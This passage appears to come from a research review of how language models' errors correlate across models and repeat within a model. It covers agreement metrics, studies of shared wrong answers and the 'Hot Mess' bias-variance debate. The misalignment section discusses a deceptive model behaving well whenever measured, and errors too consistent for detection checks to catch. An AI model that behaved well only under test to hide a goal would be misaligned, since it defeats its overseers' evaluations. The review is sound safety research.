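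Human supervision works much better when a correct answer is easy to verify, however hard it was to find. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* quotes Wout Schellaert, one of Zhou's co-authors, as saying that user supervision is not the solution, but that goes too far as a general rule, since people did check easy additions and anagrams successfully. For an organization deciding where to rely on human review, how hard an answer is to check may therefore matter more than how hard the question is.

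As models improve, it becomes harder to judge how much to trust them. Someone who reads 100 answers from a model that errs 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch costly mistakes, and that convincing false answers are harder to notice than obvious ones. The total number of undetected errors could still fall because there are fewer errors to miss, but it will fall more slowly than the error rate if people check less as accuracy rises.

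Success on a harder task is also weak evidence that a model can do an easier one. A hospital that has seen a model pass a medical licensing exam still has to test whether it can copy a list of drugs correctly, although nobody would test a doctor on that. This difference between people and models can help when both work on a case, as in medical diagnosis, because each may get right what the other misses. A reviewer who only looks over the model's answer gets less of that benefit, especially on an easy case where neither the reviewer nor the model gives any sign of doubt.

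## Whether stronger models share more of their mistakes

Asking a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two large studies from 2025 found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. Part of this result probably comes from the test questions and answer keys, and it is not yet clear whether the trend continues among the newest models.

### How CAPA differs from error consistency

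To make CAPA treat different wrong answers as disagreement, Goel and colleagues changed both parts of the formula for error consistency. The observed overlap is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. The expected overlap is lower than before, because two models that are both wrong by chance will often choose different options. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models choosing among them at random pick the same one with probability 1/(k − 1). For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

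expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Both are wrong on 20% of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 15%. Since each model is wrong on 30%, each is wrong alone on 10%, and both are right on the remaining 60%.

| | Observed | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
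| Error consistency | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52 |
| CAPA | 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.48 ≈ 0.48 |

If the models gave the same wrong answer on only 5% of the questions, error consistency would still be 0.52, but CAPA would fall to 0.27.

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. The observed overlap becomes the chance that the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities, and p₁ and p₂ become the average probability each gives to the right answer. This makes CAPA sensitive to confidence. Two identical models that give 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong answers on every question have an observed overlap of 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. This is exactly the expected value, so their CAPA is 0. Two identical models that are right on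 70% of the questions but always certain of their answer have a CAPA of 1. If stronger models are also more confident, CAPA could rise without any change in which answers they choose. But when Goel and colleagues computed CAPA from the chosen answers alone, it still rose with capability.

### The trend across 130 models

The 130 models came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download. They included Pythia models with as few as 160 million parameters and Qwen models with up to 110 billion, but no closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has exam-style questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

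Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. This kept the accuracies similar and prevented closely related models from raising the average. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the reasoning tasks, though the results for individual reasoning tasks are noisier because each task has at most 250 questions.

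Error consistency also rose. Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two models' full probability distributions without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend. This is only weak evidence against a rise, since two weak models can score as similar just because both spread their probability over all the options.

Some of the rise was almost inevitable, because a model with 160 million parameters can do little more than guess on such questions, and two models' guesses match only by chance. It matters more to anyone using one model to check another whether the rise continues among models good enough to use.

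### Agreement when both models are wrong

The other large study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers a stronger group of models. It includes 349 of the 500 most accurate models on the same Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models from HELM, some of them closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to the questions they both miss. In the worked example above, this agreement when both are wrong is 15 / 20, or 75%.

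| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, stood out for giving the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain unless they are related.

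The researchers fitted a regression to separate the possible reasons for agreement. It estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The table shows the regression's prediction for two models from different companies with different architectures, and how that prediction changes if they share either a company or an architecture. "More accurate" and "less accurate" mean one standard deviation above or below the average model.

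| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both less accurate | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both more accurate | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Both average, same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Both average, same architecture | 0.47 | no data |

On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. On Hugging Face, agreement was about five percentage points higher between two stronger models than between two weaker ones, a slightly smaller effect than that of sharing a company or an architecture. The effect of accuracy may be smaller there because Kim and colleagues had left out the weakest models, which narrowed the range. If so, much of the steep rise across the 130 models could come from the weakest ones.

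On Hugging Face, after the regression controlled for accuracy, a model one standard deviation larger agreed with others only 0.1 percentage points more often. Larger models are usually more accurate, so size may still affect agreement through accuracy. Models of similar size also agreed more than models of very different sizes.

The published margins of error for these effects are too small. The Hugging Face regression treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations, although they come from only 349 models and each model appears in 348 pairs.

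### Harder questions and tempting options

Both studies dealt with some of the other possible reasons for the trend, but neither dealt with all of them.

| Possible reason | Goel and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models fail mainly on harder questions | Compared CAPA across levels of difficulty | No control |
| Some questions have one tempting wrong option | No control | No control |
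| Some official answers are wrong | No control | No control |
| Models are related to each other | Compared only different developers | Included company and architecture in the regression |
| Multiple choice limits the possible mistakes | No control | Added a test with ratings of résumés |

Differences in question difficulty can make two models look similar when they have nothing else in common. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each have a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance on a hard one, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Even if the models succeed or fail independently on each question, both will be wrong on about 15% of the questions, more than the 9% expected from their overall accuracies. Error consistency will be about 0.30, and CAPA will be about 0.17 if the models choose among the wrong options at random. Capable models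 may show this effect more than weak ones, because all questions are equally hard for a model that guesses.

To test for this, Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. But the check combined all the accuracy bands, so it doesn't show how much of the trend would remain among equally difficult questions.

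Tempting wrong options are a more serious problem. CAPA's chance level assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly. If one wrong option gets 70% of the wrong answers and the other two get 15% each, independent models that are both wrong will agree 54% of the time, not 33%. That is close to the HELM average of 60%. Strong models' remaining errors, like students' wrong answers, may come mostly from questions with such an option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to right.

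One way to allow for this is to measure how tempting the options are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide, then checked whether the pair agreed more often than that.

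Tieman and Markou then tested whether this extra agreement was higher for models that write alike. They measured how much better two models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together than separately, as in file compression, adjusting for length and choice of characters. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. Tempting options alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so some shared errors seem to come from similarities between particular models. Because they held capability fixed, their result doesn't show whether these similarities account for more shared errors as models improve.

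A shared error does the same harm to someone relying on a second model whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps predict where else the models will share errors. For example, two models that pick the same wrong option on a multiple-choice exam might make different mistakes when they have to write their own answers.

### Errors in the answer key

If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both know the right one will appear to make the same mistake. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for such questions, using the answers of 114 models. For each question, they fitted a curve relating a model's ability to its chance of giving the official answer. That chance rises with ability when the official answer is right but falls when it is wrong, because stronger models reject the wrong answer more often.

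GPT-5.4, weighing the judgements of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 questions that best fitted this second pattern as mislabelled. This check is somewhat circular, since a mistake shared by all the strong models would look like an error in the answer key. But Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand and found clear cases of mislabelling, including errors that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones. MMLU-Pro, which both of the 2025 studies used, was one source of copied errors.

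A few errors in a test's answer key can make stronger models appear to share many more of their mistakes. Suppose 3% of the official answers on a four-option test are wrong, and two models make their real mistakes independently. If each model knows half the answers, they will agree on about 34% of the questions marked wrong for both. If each knows 90%, they will agree on about 73%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both are ones they both answered correctly.

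Wrong answer keys could account for part of the rise on HELM, where the questions are easier, but they explain much less on MMLU-Pro. If each question had ten options and models knew 60% of the answers, agreement would rise only from 11% to about 16% if 3% of the keys were wrong. Kim and colleagues found 42%. Even strong models in the 2025 data made many real errors on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 51% on the part that Goel and colleagues used to study AI judges.

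Models also share errors when the answer key is almost certainly right. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge statements from several datasets. One dataset has simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and its labels contain almost no errors. On the false statements in that dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.28.

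### Related models and the multiple-choice format

Distillation, or training one model on the output of another, can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Comparing only models from different developers removes the most obvious cases but not all of them. Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, one of the 130 models, is a compressed version of a Mistral model, but it counts as coming from a different developer. Companies also don't always disclose whose output they trained on.

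In newer measurements, belonging to the same family explains only a small part of the error that models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of older tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.36 against 0.26, with a method based on models' internal states, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when they compared only models of similar size.

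The simplest way the multiple-choice format can create agreement between models is through a preference for certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, such a preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a marginal pattern remained once Ali accounted for it. Letter preferences are therefore more of a reason to distrust results for weak models than for strong ones.

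Tests that aren't multiple choice also show shared errors, but these are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the combinations themselves and calculated the difference between each model's ratings and their own. These differences correlated at about 0.65 for average models from different companies, and more strongly for pairs of models that were both closer to the human ratings overall. But a careless human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction, just as a wrong answer key does.

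Correlated errors are also hard to interpret in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and cites earlier work that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even if the models had nothing in common. The gap between models and people is notable, but the human figures come from a different study.

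The multiple-choice format can also hide shared failures. Chen asked models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without showing the four options. All the models failed on the same 12.7% of the questions, but such joint failures largely disappeared when the options were shown. When a large group of models chooses among four options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. A panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, so the 12.7% figure also depends on the judges' accuracy. It doesn't show that the models gave the same wrong answers.

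### Evidence from newer models

Most studies from 2026 measure how many errors current models share, not whether stronger models share more of them. The few that compare models of different strength don't clearly confirm that stronger models keep sharing more of them.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong options as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than the models' preferences for particular answer letters would explain. Ding does not report this for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. The comparison was small and exploratory, so there may have been too few errors to detect an effect. Still, this pattern is not what one would expect if agreement on wrong answers rose steadily with capability.

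Weaker models can also resemble each other closely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the scores of the worst-performing models across 62 tasks. But the study measures how far models' responses drift, not wrong answers on a test, so it provides little evidence about whether shared mistakes become more common as models improve.

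*CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgements with people's in many psychology experiments. Two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. The researchers attribute this mostly to the difficulty of the experiments, so the overlap is weak evidence that the models struggle in the same places because they are alike.

Models that share many errors can still disagree often. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave different answers to 16% to 76% of MMLU-Pro questions, and that even pairs with nearly equal accuracy differed substantially. This is compatible with the 2025 results, since the two models in the worked example disagree on 25% of the questions despite a CAPA of 0.48. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes and still miss far more than a model with independent errors would.

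### A misconception that four models share

Averages don't show which mistakes models share. For example, in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 living and extinct writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left or has a phonetic component. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, each from a different company.

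All four models gave the wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. Of these, 75 asked whether a script was "used for religion", far more than if random mistakes had been spread fairly evenly over the ten features. In all 75 cases, the models answered yes and the database's answer was no. Over all ten features, the models wrongly answered yes about four times as often as they wrongly answered no. Without the religion questions, the ratio was still 1.77 to 1. The models also tended to make errors on the same features, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 for each pair of models.

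The models seem to have picked this up from human writing. Accounts of little-known scripts often mention temples, priests or sacred texts, so a model trained on little text about a particular script may by default describe its use as religious. Fukui attributes the errors to shared training text, since the four companies built their models separately. Asking a second or third model would not have exposed any of these 172 errors.

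Some of them may be disagreements about definitions, though. Missionaries have printed Bibles in many scripts, and Fukui uses Bible translations elsewhere in the study to measure how efficiently models process different scripts. Whether such a script is "used for religion" depends on what the question means. The people who coded the features for the database agreed well with each other, but the models saw only the bare question. Also, because the questions are yes-or-no, any two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The tendency to say yes is better evidence of a shared misconception than the number 172.

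### Why mistakes may converge

The most plausible cause of these shared mistakes is shared training text. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so their training data contains the same falsehoods and gaps. In the experiments on image classifiers, networks with different designs also shared many errors when they were trained on the same pictures.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models with similar designs make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba, which uses an alternative to the transformer design of most language models, with transformers of similar size and accuracy. They conclude that design may matter less than training data. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, Falcon's transformer had a higher CAPA with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also a transformer (0.17), than with Falcon Mamba, which comes from its own developer (0.11). Kim and colleagues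 found more agreement between models with the same architecture, but their data include many modified versions of the same base models, which share training as well as design.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, may also make models more alike. CAPA rose more steeply for instruction-tuned models than for base models. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because developers use similar instruction data. Another possibility is that instruction tuning makes models more confident, which can raise CAPA by itself. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions by their chosen answers alone would help separate these explanations.

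Similar mistakes could also come from similar internal representations, the patterns of activity in which a model encodes information. Kim and colleagues point to research showing that representations from different models can be translated into each other. Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors inside models by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, but their errors were at least as correlated across models (0.28, against 0.25 for the answers). This suggests that at least some shared errors arise before a model turns what it has encoded into an answer. But similar representations don't explain why the models are wrong, since they could equally lead models to agree on the truth.

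Reasoning before answering may contribute to shared mistakes in some newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models and found that a model's wrong answers matched one another more often with reasoning on. This would make two models agree more if both settled on the same wrong answer, but less if they settled on different ones.

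Stronger models may also share a larger fraction of their mistakes because they lose their separate mistakes first, without gaining more shared ones. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that improvement removes errors peculiar to one model faster than errors common to all. It bases this assumption on the two 2025 studies, so it adds no independent evidence, but the idea fits their results. Suppose two weaker HELM models are both wrong on 400 of 1,000 questions, and two stronger ones are both wrong on 100. At the rates the regression predicts, the weaker pair would give the same wrong answer to about 208 questions and the stronger pair to about 74. The stronger pair makes far fewer identical mistakes, but when both models are wrong, they are less likely to give different answers that would alert someone to the error.

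## Systematic and random errors in a single model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers a question wrongly may give the same wrong answer on a second attempt, a different one or the right one. An error that changes on each attempt is not a misconception, and a supervisor can't easily predict it. But such errors are easier to fix than ones that repeat, because asking several times and taking the most common answer removes many of them.

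Researchers disagree about whether larger models' errors are more random or more systematic. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers count changing answers as a share of all questions and others count them as a share of errors.

### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the truth, and variance, which is how much individual results scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one that gives a different weight each time has variance. Machine learning researchers have traditionally measured variance across several training runs of a model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) instead measures how much a fixed model's answers vary over repeated attempts at the same question.

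Suppose option A is right, and a model picks A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. If each answer is written as a pair of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the other, the right answer is (1, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6). The squared distance between them is the bias term:

bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72

The variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer. This distance is 0.72 when the model picks A and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 when it picks B, so:

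variance = 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48

The total error is 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.20. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance) = 0.48 / 1.20 = 0.4

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. If the model in the example spread its wrong answers evenly over three options, it would score 0.6. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance over all questions by the total error, so questions with more error have more weight.

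When a model picks either the right option or one particular wrong one, this score equals its accuracy on the question. If the model is right with probability p, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the total error is 2(1 − p), and dividing the first by the second gives p. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9, although its answers vary less than those of the model in the example.

### Longer reasoning

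Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU) and fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench). They also asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, and for SWE-bench they compared which software tests each attempt passed. Their main results use a logarithmic version of error-incoherence, but they report similar patterns with squared error.

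Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Those questions may simply be harder, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. On SWE-bench, the same was true of attempts in which the model took more actions.

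However, when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that an attempt is going badly than a cause of it.

The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could make a plausible case for several. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The experiment can't rule this out. Even then, long reasoning would be a useful warning that another attempt might give a different answer.

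### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, they also had lower error-incoherence than smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Both bias and variance still fell on these questions as models grew, but bias fell faster.

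Qwen3 showed a similar result on GPQA. On MMLU, Google's Gemma 3 models also showed a slight rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues, revised after criticism, calls the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

A clearer trend appeared in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by taking small steps downhill. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. They conclude that the models learned the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably. But the models always chose their most probable output, so the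 variance comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts. The smallest models also got stuck partway, which kept their variance down.

Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, defends the claim about size by pointing out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings, the artificial task and a survey. In the survey, some people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by how coherently they behave. It had only 11 raters and recorded their impressions, not errors. The mixed result from the exam questions is therefore the best evidence about the errors of real language models.

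### Objections to the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence rises with accuracy because of how it is calculated. To demonstrate this, they made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code.

| The nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
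| Four right, the rest split three and two between the wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

Under the logarithmic formula, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, above one that answers at random. The formula treats a model's most common answer as nearly the whole of its average answer, so if that answer is right, there is almost no bias and nearly all the error counts as variance.

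Over a whole test, a model's error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from its usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of 100 questions and misses each of the other 60 one time in ten. On average it makes 46 errors, 6 of them random, so it scores about 0.13. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 5 questions and misses each of the other 95 one time in twenty. On average it makes 9.75 errors, 4.75 of them random, so it scores about 0.49. The larger model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is nearly four times as high.

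The measure is still useful. Random slips make up about half of the larger model's errors in this example, which matters to anyone who wants to know what its next mistake will be like. But the name "incoherence" suggests erratic behaviour, which the ratio does not measure. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses that word, while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a comment, one author suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency".

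The objection about accuracy applies much less to the results on reasoning length. Longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate. Across questions, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. If the formula alone were responsible, error-incoherence should have fallen as well, but it rose.

Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, so larger models are more consistent overall. But a model that is nearly always right gives nearly the same answers each time, so these measures largely reflect accuracy too, and don't show whether the remaining errors are random.

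A fairer test would use only the wrong answers. Althoubi's study of reasoning in Qwen3 models measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Althoubi compared models with reasoning switched on and off, but the published figures also allow a comparison by size. With reasoning off, the 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched less often than the 8-billion-parameter model's on all five tests. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match was 0.297 for the larger model and 0.379 for the smaller one. With reasoning on, the larger model's wrong answers matched less often on three of the five tests. These results give some support to the idea that larger models' errors are more scattered, but most of the differences are small, and the two models missed different problems.

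Answers can also vary without any error, because a question is ambiguous or a model has no preference between the options. This matters most for the safety questions, which don't have a right answer the way a chemistry question does. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions designed to avoid both problems, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped compatible answers. On average, a model gave answers amounting to the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question.

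### Conclusions about misalignment

Hägele and colleagues chose this measure because it bears on AI safety. They argue that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, would fail consistently, which would appear as bias. Failures dominated by variance would look more like industrial accidents. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. They conclude that such accidents may be relatively more likely than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, which would make it relatively more important to prevent developers from training models towards badly chosen goals.

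RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a ratio can't justify this reassurance. A very capable model might make almost no errors, nearly all of them random, and still pursue a harmful goal. RobertM adds that the small models in the artificial task had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence of what a capable model would try to do. Finally, a deceptive model might behave well whenever people measure it.

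Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive model fits the framework, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome and its errors would therefore count as bias. That is true if the test captures the outcome, but if the model misbehaves only outside tests, the measured error won't include the misbehaviour. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that trends measured in small systems often continue in much larger ones, and so are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments. This is a reasonable argument for making such measurements, but the trend with size was inconsistent, and nearly all the tasks had fixed right answers. On such tasks, a model that always gives the same wrong answer, for example to a chemistry question, has a misconception, which is no reason to think it has a hidden goal.

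Varied behaviour can also serve a constant goal. One commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves partly at random, so varied moves don't show that a player lacks a constant goal.

The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" may group together failures that need different remedies. A model may lose track of an instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have the information and still weigh it wrongly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix only the first kind. The post's guess that this kind is the most common in long tasks is plausible, but the post does not test it.

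### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that change between answers separately from errors that repeat, which avoids the problems of a ratio. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, using science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

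As the models grew, errors that changed between attempts became much less common, but self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. Scaling therefore seems to remove mainly the errors that a second attempt might have exposed.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, whether an error meets the strict standard of sixteen matching answers depends on the model's confidence. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time has only about a 21% chance of repeating it in all 15 extra answers. At 99%, the chance is 86%. As models grew more confident, some changing errors may therefore have become self-consistent and replaced self-consistent errors that disappeared, which would keep the total level. Second, mistakes in the answer key could also keep the total level, since a strong model will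 give the same right answer every time and the researchers will count it as a self-consistent error.

Semantic entropy, a common check for mistakes, fails on self-consistent errors. It groups a model's answers to a question by meaning and treats a wide spread as a warning. Tan and colleagues measured how often such a check rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on changing errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, because self-consistent errors have no spread and some right answers do. But other checks also did worse on self-consistent errors, including classifiers that use a model's internal activity. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, one such classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

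Size may not be the only cause. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. In 68.4% of the cases where the instruction-tuned models were confidently wrong, they repeated exactly the same invented name or fact in ten new attempts. Tan and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their study can't separate the effects of that training from those of size.

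Choosing a model because its answers are consistent is also risky. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with equal scores on medical benchmarks, those that applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where it made mistakes.

### Steady only for one wording

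A model can repeat a wrong answer only because the prompt never changes. Ding's study of repeated sampling includes tests that several people ran separately, with different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it, so chance in a single run doesn't fully explain these errors. But when Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Some apparent misconceptions therefore partly reflected a preference for a position on the list. This preference counts as bias when the order is fixed, but much of it becomes variance when researchers shuffle the options.

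Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, studied how wording affects the answers of 13 models. They turned off random sampling and had GPT-4.1-mini reword factual questions and mathematics problems. Two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and people who examined a sample agreed that 92–98% kept the original meaning.

A model's average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points across wordings, but its results on many individual questions changed. Faghih and colleagues calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Each result was correct, incorrect or, for the factual questions only, not attempted. The highest mismatch rate was 23%. In some cases, a model failed the original wording of 30% of the test's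 questions but answered each of them correctly in at least one other version.

Larger models and models that reasoned at length were steadier on average. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the study. Its last column divides the mismatch rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly in their original wording.

| Test | Model | Not correct | Mismatch rate | Mismatches per 100 questions not correct |
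|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6B | 37.3% | 17.7% | 47 |
| | 32B | 5.8% | 4.1% | 71 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6B | 41.1% | 23.3% | 57 |
| | 32B | 7.5% | 6.2% | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.6B | 79.6% | 21.9% | 27 |
| | 32B | 34.8% | 13.7% | 39 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.6B | 100% | 9.1% | 9 |
| | 32B | 95.8% | 15.0% | 16 |

On three of the four tests, the larger model's results changed less often with the wording. The exception is SimpleQA, where the smallest model was steady partly because it never gave a correct answer. But relative to the number of questions it got wrong, the larger model's results changed more often on all four tests. The last column is only a rough guide, since it includes changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, but it is consistent with the results of Hägele and colleagues on hard questions. These figures don't show whether a model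 repeats the same wrong answer, because two different wrong answers count as the same result.

### How far the results agree

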